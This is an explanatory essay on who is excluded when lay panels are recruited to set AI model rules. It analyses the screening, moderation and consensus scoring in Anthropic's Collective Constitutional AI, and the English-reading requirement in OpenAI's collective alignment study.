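# Who gets excluded when lay panels are recruited to set AI behavior norms

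## How a lay panel is chosen and where people are lost

A lay panel is a group of non-experts recruited to judge, deliberate or vote on behalf of a wider public. Courts have long used such panels as juries, and governments convene them as citizens' assemblies. More recently, some AI developers have asked recruited members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Such an exercise can leave people out at several stages, which matters if the company later says that the public chose its model's rules. Some people are not on any list that the recruiters use. Others ignore the invitation, give the wrong answer to a screening question or give up halfway. A few finish and then have their words cut.

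Frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. Anthropic's document is an AI constitution, a set of written principles used in training. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. In the original version of the training method, developers phrase each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model writes two answers to the same prompt, a model picks the one that better fits the instruction, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model in this way on principles from the 2023 exercise. Anthropic now uses its constitution at several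 stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow its document, and OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind a revision and can never cover every situation.

### Three institutions

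A jury hears the evidence in one court case and decides whether the defendant broke a law that others have already made, not whether the law is a good one.

A citizens' assembly makes policy recommendations to a government, which may accept or ignore them. Its organizers choose members by lottery, known as sortition, and give them time to hear evidence and discuss it. Past assemblies have dealt with electoral reform in British Columbia and climate policy in the United Kingdom. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for an assembly on AI, one that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the frontier labs and national governments.

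The recruited AI consultation is the newest and least structured of the three. Participants propose or rank rules for a model, often online and without meeting each other, and the developer decides how to use the results. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model inferred possible rule changes from the rankings. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set the rest aside.

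The three differ in reach as well as in task. A verdict binds the parties to one case, while a rule in a model's specification affects everyone who talks to the model, including people in countries where the developer recruited nobody. The fit between what panels produce and what developers write is also changing. The 2023 participants wrote single statements, which suited Anthropic's constitution when it was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic has since replaced that list with a longer document that explains its reasons, and OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganized its guidance around five values. It is less obvious where a one-line rule from a member of the public would go in either document.

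### The stages of selection

All three institutions narrow a large population to a small group through roughly the same steps. Organizers first name a target population, the people they want the panel to represent. This could be US adults, the residents of one city or all users of a model, and each choice excludes different people. Organizers then need a sampling frame, the list or channel through which they can contact people. Anyone outside the frame cannot be selected, even if they would be willing to take part.

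Even a very large survey can use a sampling frame that leaves out part of its target population. For its Public Record, a survey of attitudes to AI, Anthropic (2026) collected answers from 51,993 Americans and weighted them to match all US residents aged 16 and over by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. However, the polling company YouGov found the respondents in its own opt-in online panel, which consists of people who have signed up to take surveys. People who lacked internet access or had never joined the panel could not appear in the results. Weighting gives extra influence to respondents who share the missing people's recorded traits, which helps only if the two groups think alike. A frame can also contain too few people from some places. The design called for about 1,000 completed surveys in most states, and Alaska supplied 232.

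Some people in the frame then receive an invitation, and some of those accept. Self-selection is the difference between those who accept and those who do not. For an assembly, those who say they are willing to serve form the volunteer pool, and organizers later draw the panel from it. Courts are unusual because the law requires people to answer a jury summons, although some summonses go to old addresses and some people ignore them.

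Organizers also remove people, some through screening questions that determine eligibility, such as whether a prospective juror is a citizen. Removal for bias depends instead on what a person thinks. In a challenge for cause, a judge removes a prospective juror after finding that the person cannot be impartial; a peremptory strike lets one party remove a juror without giving a reason. Many assemblies and consultations don't remove people for bias and instead use quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from a given group. The next stage is attrition, the loss of people after they have been selected or have started.

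In the last stage, someone turns what members said into a document, and a participant can stay to the end and still find that it includes nothing they said.

The table lists the counterparts. Its jury column follows general practice in the United States, though details vary by court. The order of the middle stages also varies. An online survey may screen people in the first minute, while an assembly may check eligibility on the reply form.

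| Stage | Jury | Citizens' assembly | Recruited AI consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adult citizens living in the court's district | Residents of a country, region or city | US adults for Huang and colleagues; people worldwide for OpenAI |
| Sampling frame | Voter rolls, often merged with driver's license lists | Address files or population registers | People whom a survey company or other recruiter can reach online |
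| Invitation | A summons | A letter to randomly chosen people or households | An online request to take part |
| Acceptance | A legal duty, though some people do not respond | A reply that puts the person in the volunteer pool | A decision to start the survey |
| Screening | Citizenship, age, language and criminal record; excuses for hardship | Usually age and residence | Some familiarity with generative AI for Huang and colleagues; ability to read English for OpenAI |
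| Removal for bias | Challenges for cause and peremptory strikes | Rare for opinions; some organizers bar politicians | No usual counterpart; moderators may remove offensive statements |
| Quota selection | None | A lottery within quotas on traits such as age, gender and region | Balancing on age, gender, income and geography for Huang and colleagues |
| Attrition | Jurors whom the judge excuses during the trial; alternates step in | Members who stop attending | People who leave the task unfinished |
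| Editing | Very little: a verdict, usually without reasons | Staff may help members draft recommendations | Staff remove, merge and reword statements, or infer rules from rankings |

### How moderate losses add up

A group's share of the final panel depends on its starting share and on how well it survives each stage. Let $s_g$ be the share of the target population that belongs to group $g$. Let $r_{g,k}$ be the group's retention rate at stage $k$: of the members who reached that stage, the fraction who got past it. With $K$ stages, the group's final share is

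$$f_g = \frac{s_g \times r_{g,1} \times r_{g,2} \times \cdots \times r_{g,K}}{\sum_h \left( s_h \times r_{h,1} \times r_{h,2} \times \cdots \times r_{h,K} \right)}$$

The numerator is the fraction of the population that belongs to $g$ and gets through. The denominator adds the same product for every group, so the final shares sum to one.

When a group is less likely to pass each stage of recruitment, its disadvantages multiply. For example, if groups A and B start with 50 people each, and A passes two stages at rates of 80% and 90% while B passes them at 60% and 70%, A falls to 40 people and then 36, and B falls to 30 and then 21. About 63% of the 57 people left come from A and 37% from B. Either stage alone would have had a milder effect, with a split of 57% to 43% after the first or 56% to 44% after the second. B's pass rate is 75% of A's at the first stage and about 78% of A's at the second,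 so roughly 58 members of B remain for every 100 of A.

A low response rate doesn't necessarily distort a panel's makeup. If 3% of invited people reply in every group, each group's share stays the same. But if a group's rate is zero at any stage, the product of its rates across all stages is also zero, and no later stage can bring the group back. This is the case for people outside the sampling frame.

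Quotas work by deliberately keeping a different share of each group. If 36 members of A and 21 of B remain, an organizer can make the panel even again by keeping all 21 from B and only 21 from A. But those 21 members of B may see things differently from the 29 who did not get through.

The formula also holds for groupings that nobody records. In the Public Record survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. If, hypothetically, these people accepted an AI company's invitation twice as often as everyone else, they would make up about 26% of those who accept. Quotas on age, gender and region would not correct this unless trust was closely correlated with those traits.

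### What "representative" can mean

Organizers often call their panels "representative," which can refer to a panel's makeup, how its members were chosen, or what outsiders think of them.

In the most familiar sense, a panel is representative when its makeup resembles the population's. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that studies public policy, writes of a final group that "is a microcosm of society" (quoted in Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*). In practice, organizers choose the attributes on which the panel should resemble the population and set quotas on each one. Such quotas don't control combinations of attributes, so a panel could be half women and half graduates without including a single woman graduate. They also don't control attributes the organizers left out. Kalayci and colleagues tested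 this by treating 1,151 UK survey respondents as a volunteer pool and drawing panels from it by computer. Panels that met demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of concern about climate change no better than uniform random draws did, and adding a quota on party affiliation barely helped. A quota on climate concern itself reduced the mismatch substantially.

The procedural sense is that everyone had an equal chance. The OECD says nearly everyone should have an equal chance "of being invited", a much weaker condition than an equal chance of serving, because each later stage has its own retention rates. Equal chances can also conflict with resemblance. Suppose the 36 people from A and 21 from B are volunteers for 20 seats. A plain lottery gives each of them a 35% chance and produces, on average, between 12 and 13 members from A and between 7 and 8 from B. Reserving ten seats for each group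 restores the even split, but gives a volunteer from A a 28% chance and a volunteer from B a 48% chance. Counted from the original 50 people in each group, however, reserving seats is the equal arrangement, because each group gets ten seats per 50 people. Which rule treats people equally therefore depends on whether one counts from the invitation or from the volunteer pool.

Finally, people outside a panel may not accept that its members speak for them. Kalayci and colleagues showed UK respondents pairs of invented assembly candidates and asked which would represent them better. The profiles listed gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region, plus party affiliation, concern about climate change, or both. For a general-purpose assembly, a mismatch in party reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen far more than a mismatch in any demographic trait. For a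 climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when party was not shown. When both were shown, party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic traits. The candidates were hypothetical and the choices had no consequences for respondents, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how people would receive a real panel. It suggests, though, that a panel could match the census and still seem unrepresentative to many people. Acceptance also doesn't settle whether a panel has authority over people, since they sometimes accept bodies that have no right to bind them and reject others that do.

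Huang and colleagues described their participants as a representative sample of US adults, meaning that the sample resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. They did not want to claim that the participants "spoke for" particular demographic groups, and they tried to avoid strong claims that the input represented the will of the US public as a whole.

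## Who was screened out when Anthropic asked the public for AI principles

Anthropic ran its 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI. Huang and colleagues considered advertising on social media, publishing op-eds, approaching people in their own networks, and asking members of groups such as Black in AI to recruit others. They chose a sample of US adults as a manageable first step. Most of the other methods would probably have favored people already interested in AI, but the team then added two screening questions that favored the same people.

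### The sample

Huang and colleagues recruited the 1,002 participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company. They balanced the sample on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics did not let them include it. A shortage of Black or Hispanic participants could therefore have gone uncorrected.

A similar exercise from the same year shows that this can happen. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports on three samples of Americans, each 7% Hispanic, compared with 19% in the census, despite demographic balancing. The participants were also more excited and less concerned about AI than the Americans surveyed that year by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. PureSpectrum's respondents may have differed from these, but the result shows that a sample balanced on a few traits may not be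 balanced on attitudes to AI.

### The two screening questions

The first question was what topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month. The options were the economy, "Generative AI/Chat GPT", TikTok, the 2024 elections and none of these. The second question was what news articles they had read in the last four months. The options were the same AI option, food, the US economy, social media, music and none of these.

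Huang and colleagues describe the rule in two ways. In the main text of their paper, they say they filtered out people with no familiarity with generative AI by asking whether they had read news articles about it "or" discussed it with family and friends. In the appendix, they say they invited people who gave the AI answer to the first question "and" to the second. They also gave the stricter "and" version in Anthropic's announcement of the project, so that is probably the rule they used, with the "or" being loose wording.

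The two rules admit very different numbers of people. Let $R$ be the event that a person has read about generative AI and $D$ the event that the person has discussed it. Then

$$P(R \text{ or } D) = P(R) + P(D) - P(R \text{ and } D)$$

Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 have read about AI, 30 have discussed it and 20 have done both. The "or" rule admits 50 people and the "and" rule admits 20. The "and" rule can never admit more people than have done the less common activity. Someone who followed AI closely in the newspaper but had no friends who cared about it would fail. So would someone who used ChatGPT every day at work but didn't read articles about AI or talk about it at home, because neither question asked about use.

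The announcement calls the questions multiple choice but does not specify whether people could tick more than one answer. If they could tick only one, someone who had discussed both ChatGPT and the economy might have chosen the economy and not been invited.

### Why the team used a screen

Huang and colleagues used the filter because a pilot without it had produced poor data, even though they had tried other ways of educating participants about the topic. In the appendix they call the unwanted submissions "spammy", and in the announcement they describe participants as confused. One pilot submission, which began "The first time you have a chance at the top", made no clear point and reads like predictive text.

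Spam and confusion are different problems, because a person rushing through surveys for a reward can produce nonsense while knowing plenty about AI. Someone who picked one option at random on each question would have a one in five chance of choosing the AI answer on the first and a one in six chance on the second. The "and" rule would therefore admit one random clicker in 30, while the "or" rule would admit one in three. Excluding random clickers may be much of the reason the screen worked. If so, an attention check, meaning a question that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, might have removed many of the same people without removing attentive people who had never heard of ChatGPT.

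An attention check would not have helped people who were paying attention but still did not understand the task. Huang and colleagues found that participants were also often confused in pilots without example statements, so they added 21 examples to the final version. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from the screen.

Huang and colleagues recommend that future projects in communities with little exposure to generative AI provide more extensive education, more time and resources for deliberation, and language and presentation adapted to local norms. But by the figures they used, about four in ten American adults had no exposure to ChatGPT in early 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project later worked with non-expert groups on guidelines for AI, and reported in *Community Models* that the groups had identified needs that outside expert panels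 were unlikely to find, such as prioritizing legal counsel over parole officers. This is the organization's assessment of its own work, but it suggests that unfamiliarity with AI need not stop people from contributing, although whether it can ever justify excluding them is a separate question.

### Testing the 58% defense

Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not "overly bias" the sample, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), which surveyed 10,701 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Of these adults, 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 39% a little and 42% nothing. Only 14% had tried it.

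Participants had to have read an article about generative AI in the last four months and discussed it with friends or family in the last month, a much stricter requirement than having heard a little about ChatGPT. Pew did not ask about either activity, so its figures allow only a rough estimate of how many adults would fail the screening. If everyone who had heard of ChatGPT could pass, 42% of adults would fail. If only those who had heard a lot could pass, 82% would fail. To get 1,002 participants, the team would have had to screen about 1,700 people in the first case and about 5,600 in the second. Huang and colleagues do not report how many people answered the screening questions.

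Both estimates could be too high. Awareness of ChatGPT probably grew between Pew's survey in March and the exercise later that year. People who take online surveys are also likely to know more about chatbots than the average adult. If so, PureSpectrum could not reach some of the people unfamiliar with AI, and the screen had fewer of them to remove.

Even an accurate pass rate would not show how biased the sample was. Let $p$ be the share of people who pass the screen, $a_1$ the share of them who agree with some rule, and $a_0$ the share who agree among the people who fail. Agreement in the whole population is $p a_1 + (1-p) a_0$, so a survey of only those who pass is off by

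$$(1-p)(a_1 - a_0)$$

If 80% of those who pass agree with a rule and 60% of those who fail do, the survey overstates agreement by about 8 percentage points when 58% pass, and by about 16 points when 18% pass. The majority pass rate that Huang and colleagues cite does not measure how far the two groups disagree, which matters just as much as how many people pass.

Pew's breakdowns show which groups were more likely to fail. The table gives the share of each group that had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. TechSpot reported the income figures from the same survey as the shares who had heard nothing, so the table subtracts those from 100%. The last column divides each group's rate by the 58% for all adults. This is the factor by which the group's share of the sample would change if having heard of ChatGPT were enough to pass and nobody rebalanced the sample afterwards.

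| Group of US adults, March 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Change in the group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 79% | × 1.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | 71% | × 1.22 |
| Some college | 59% | × 1.02 |
| High school or less | 41% | × 0.71 |
| Upper income | 76% | × 1.31 |
| Middle income | 60% | × 1.03 |
| Lower income | 45% | × 0.78 |

These factors probably understate the distortion, because the gaps widen as the required level of familiarity rises. People with postgraduate degrees were 1.36 times as likely as the average adult to have heard of ChatGPT, but almost 1.8 times as likely to have heard a lot about it (32% against 18%). Pew Research Center also found that 78% of Asian adults had heard of ChatGPT, compared with around 60% of White adults and close to 50% of both Black and Hispanic adults. Men were more likely to have heard of it than women, and adults under 30 were more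 likely than older adults.

Huang and colleagues balanced the sample on age, gender and income but not on education, so people who had not gone to college could be scarce. Balancing on income would have helped a little, since people with less schooling tend to earn less. Even where balancing gave a group the right share of the sample, the screen still affected which of its members took part. By Pew's measure, at most 45% of lower-income adults could have passed, against 76% of upper-income adults, so the lower-income participants were probably less typical of their group than the upper-income participants were of theirs. Older participants were probably less typical of their group too. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 31% of adults under 30 had used it for entertainment, compared with only 4% of those aged 65 and over, which suggests that many older people who knew the name had little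 else to say about it.

Some evidence suggests that the missing people might not have voted very differently. In its much larger Public Record survey, Anthropic found that on most questions Americans were not heavily divided over AI by party, geography or education, and differed mainly in how strongly they felt. If this was already true in 2023, losing people with less education may have changed the results only slightly. But that survey was also online, came years later and covered attitudes to AI in general, and people who all want companies to be accountable can still disagree about whether a chatbot should give medical advice.

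The same screen would remove fewer people today because lack of awareness is a much smaller obstacle than it was. In early 2025, 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 20% had heard nothing about it, according to the Pew Research Center. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) covers a later Pew survey, in which 49% used AI chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. A regular user who doesn't read or talk about AI would still fail the screen.

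Later descriptions of the exercise tended to omit the screen. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the participants "a representative group of 1,000 Americans" in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues use the more careful "roughly representative" and present the method as a way to increase representation, but they don't mention the screening questions. "US adults who have recently read about and discussed generative AI" would have described the sampled population more accurately.

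### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues let people add a statement only after they had voted on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that anyone who quit before then could vote but not propose a rule.

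The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The reported average is 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38 each. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people. Huang and colleagues mention removing "invalid participants" when they processed the data, so the gap may reflect a hundred or so people whose votes they later discarded. It may also be an arithmetic error.

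The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, along with those about product features rather than values. They removed 852 statements and kept 275, roughly a quarter of the original number. Huang and colleagues do not break down the removals by reason. The reasons matter because removing an "irrelevant" statement, unlike removing a duplicate, may remove its idea from the platform altogether.

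The team acknowledged that some of the moderation decisions were debatable. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. They also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

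The 21 example statements, which Polis calls seed statements, stayed in the pool, and participants voted on them alongside the public's own. Seven drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, since they were few among 275 statements and mainly the earliest voters would have seen them. There is some reason to doubt this, because at least nine of the 75 principles in the final document repeat or absorb the wording of a seed, including the rules against torture, slavery and cruelty and against threatening or aggressive behavior. Participants voted for these principles but did not write them. The two conflicting "public statements" that Huang and colleagues cite as lacking consensus, one favoring the common good and the other individual liberty, were also seeds.

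### How the consensus score works

Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus, a score designed to stop a majority from outvoting a minority. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. It uses principal components analysis to place each person on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar voting records lie close together. It then divides the map into groups using k-means clustering, which produced two in this exercise.

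The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over all opinion groups $G$, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The scores in the exercise ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar length and density. The last statements included scored about 0.723, so the statement in the example passes. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees, or if one group agrees unanimously and 72% of the other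 agrees.

Now suppose a third group had taken part, and that only half of its members agreed with the statement. The score would fall to 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.50, or about 0.38, far below the cut-off. The third group would not need to be large. If it made up 5% of participants and the other two made up 60% and 35%, overall agreement would still be 86%, yet the score would be 0.38. (An extra group would lower the scores of other statements too, and a cut-off based on the number of ideas would then move down with them. The statement would fail only if it also fell far enough in the ranking.)

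The formula gives a small group considerable power to block a rule, but only if members of that group were recruited. A group that nobody sampled adds no factor to the product. This is equivalent to multiplying by 1, so the score is the same as if everyone in that group had agreed.

However, Polis groups people by how they vote, not by demographics. If the people who failed the screen had taken part, they might have spread across the two existing groups and moved the agreement rates up or down. They would have formed a third group only if enough of them voted alike and differently from everyone else. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which examined 119 Polis conversations, points out that the platform also limits the number of groups, reporting between two and five however varied the opinions are. A minority too small to form a cluster gets no factor of its own, and its votes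 count only as part of a larger group's average.

Gelauff also found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements in their conversations. In Anthropic's exercise, the average participant voted on roughly one in eight of the 275 statements that survived moderation. Each statement therefore received no more than about 140 votes on average, or 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which makes the product of the two groups' rates uncertain by about 0.05. The median statement's product, 0.70, was less than 0.05 from the cut-off. For statements in the middle of the ranking, inclusion could depend on which participants saw them.

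### What the public constitution contained

Three people then merged similar statements, working independently and settling disagreements by consensus, and the team reworded the results as instructions for training. This produced the 75 principles of Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), compared with 58 in what Huang and colleagues call the standard constitution, which Anthropic's staff had written for Claude. By Huang and colleagues' count, the two share about half of their concepts. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

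Four principles in the standard constitution tell the model to avoid harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialized backgrounds, but none of the 75 public principles does. Participants had the chance to endorse two related seed statements, that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives and that it should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, but neither made it into the final document. A sample with a target for race, or one that extended beyond the United States, might have scored these statements higher, or might also have rejected them.

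### What happened to the models

Huang and colleagues trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the number of training steps. On general knowledge and language questions, the public model answered 72.3% correctly and the standard model 72.4%. On grade-school mathematics, they answered 85.6% and 85.2% correctly.

The two models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which uses questions that can't be answered from the information given to check whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The public model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability. Human raters recruited through the data-labeling company Surge AI found the two models about equally helpful. In the paper, the standard model leads on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of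 head-to-head comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe that lead as only just statistically significant, and they had reported no significant difference in their earlier announcement.

Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans of different political views. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. Although its rules came from a sample of the public, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the standard model to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion, which probably followed from the public's emphasis on impartiality.

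None of these tests shows what the missing people would have wanted. A model can avoid stereotypes about a group, for example, without following any rule that the group proposed. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution includes a principle on accessibility. But the team did not balance the sample on disability, so these results do not show that disabled people took part in proportion to their numbers, or that they would have chosen that principle over another.

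### Whether the released data can fill the gap

Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and ethical concerns. They say such an analysis could still be very useful for ensuring that marginalized people are adequately represented.

Huang and colleagues released the anonymized votes and the calculations behind the opinion groups in a public repository, and linked separately to a file of anonymized participant demographics. To find out whether, say, lower-income participants rejected rules that others accepted, a researcher would need an identifier shared by both files to match each person's votes to their demographics. The team identified participants by a random ID, but neither the paper nor the announcement describes a way to link the two files. Even if the files can be linked, the team had no race data from PureSpectrum to guide its sampling.

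Matching the files would help only with the people who took part. Those who failed the screen cast no votes, and no reweighting of the 1,002 participants can recover their opinions. A new survey could come closer by putting the 275 statements to people recruited without the screen and comparing their scores with those from 2023. Researchers would have to interpret the results with care, since many people who had never heard of ChatGPT in 2023 have heard of it by now.

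## Who could take part in other AI consultations

For its 2023 consultation, Anthropic recruited in one country and screened out people who had not been following AI. OpenAI recruited in 19 countries for its August 2025 collective alignment study, but required participants to be able to read English.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

About a third of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. The other 670 or so lived in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya and Japan. OpenAI reports a wide spread of ages, genders, races, education levels and amounts of AI use. However, the US has only about 4% of the world's population, so if the target population was everyone in the world, Americans had about eight times their share. The other countries had an average of 37 participants each. Even if those 37 were a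 random sample of their country, an evenly split opinion would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether, say, Kenyans and Chileans disagree.

Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to read the material in English. In a country where most people learn English at school, those who read it comfortably are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than other people there. Someone in Mexico City who uses ChatGPT every day, but only in Spanish, could not take part. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement "and other criteria introduced selection bias". In its announcement, it doesn't list the other criteria or say how it found the participants, what it paid them or how many dropped out.

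Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four candidate answers, three that OpenAI generated to cover a range of realistic opinions and a fourth from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. Participants ranked the four answers, gave their reasons, scored criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. Unlike people in Anthropic's exercise, they could not propose rules on subjects that the prompts did not cover.

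OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI also notes that it had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than the Spec's text.

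Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Norms on these subjects vary widely between countries and religions, so a different mix of participants would be most likely to change these results. An average over a sample that is one-third American could hide a sharp disagreement elsewhere. OpenAI left disagreements among the participants for later research.

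OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into possible rules. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

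OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that a person ranking single answers would not see, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. This is defensible, but it gave participants the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, and concedes that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant.

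### What OpenAI's grant program had already found

OpenAI already had some evidence about whom online recruitment misses. In 2023 it gave $100,000 grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) summarizes several of their findings about recruitment.

Some teams found that the people they recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of and enthusiastic about how AI models behaved. This is a serious problem for a consultation about model behavior, because optimism makes people more likely both to take part and to approve. Most teams also had great difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access or little experience of using the internet. Most of the recruitment platforms the teams looked into could not reach these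 people or were not available where they lived.

A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, held focus groups online and in person, but it had difficulty transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon with speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper. A participant who spoke one of these languages could attend the whole discussion and still have part of what they said lost before anyone analyzed it. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, tried to attract participants with money by building a platform where African creatives could be paid for contributing to machine learning about their own designs and backgrounds.

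Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a panel's norms may become outdated quickly even when its makeup is right. Far more people have used a chatbot since 2023, and online recruits may also be more or less optimistic than they were. Wider chatbot use does little to include people who are not online.

### Agreement across parties in the Collective Dialogues project

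*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a project by one of the ten teams, which wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each subject, the team held three online text discussions with Americans recruited through Prolific, a platform where registered users take part in studies for pay. The first two discussions had a few hundred participants at most and the last had about 1,000, with over 1,500 people per subject in total. The team paid $12 to $15 an hour, and around 90% of those recruited for each discussion finished it.

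In the first discussion, participants learned about the subject, suggested what an assistant should do and voted on each other's suggestions. The team looked for suggestions with high "bridging agreement". If $a_{ij}$ is the share of demographic group $j$ that agrees with suggestion $i$, its bridging agreement is

$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \ldots, a_{iN})$$

A suggestion with 90%, 85% and 50% agreement in three groups scores 50%, the lowest of the three, compared with 38% under the group-aware consensus score that Anthropic's exercise used. With this method, the researchers define the groups in advance by traits such as age, religion, race and party. This protects a small group whose members don't vote as a bloc, as long as someone recorded the trait and recruited enough people who have it. A group with no members in the sample cannot lower either score.

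GPT-4 turned the leading suggestions into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the team picked between 7 and 15 of them. Experts from the team's personal networks suggested revisions. The team collected feedback on the revised text in the second discussion and measured support in the last one. Overall support for the three sets of guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the team measured. Even the vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

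The team describes its participants as representative of the US population. The party figures are good evidence that the guidelines did not simply favor one side, but they can't rule out a bias shared by all parties. The participants were more excited and less concerned about AI than the Americans Pew surveyed. If 85% of AI optimists and 60% of everyone else support some guidelines, a sample that is 60% optimists will show 75% support. If only 40% of the public are optimists, true support is 70%. The same thing could happen separately among Democrats, Republicans and independents, making all three figures too high while they still agree with each other.

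Opinions within small groups are also hard to estimate precisely. The samples were 7% Hispanic, which is about 70 people out of 1,000. If 75% of 70 people support a policy, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

A panel can also reach broad agreement that leaves out the views of a determined minority who took part. According to OpenAI, every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the circumstances. Majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with.

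### How opt-in online samples work

Prolific's participants, like PureSpectrum's and YouGov's, are an opt-in sample. People hear about the platform, sign up and answer questions about themselves. When a researcher orders a study, the platform offers it to members who fit the criteria, who can choose to take it. If the study has quotas, it stays open to each group until that group's quota is filled.

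The quotas make the sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but no one knows how likely any given person was to be selected. In a survey that draws home addresses at random, researchers know how likely they were to pick each address and can calculate how many people refused. Researchers who recruit through an opt-in platform can't count the people who never thought of signing up.

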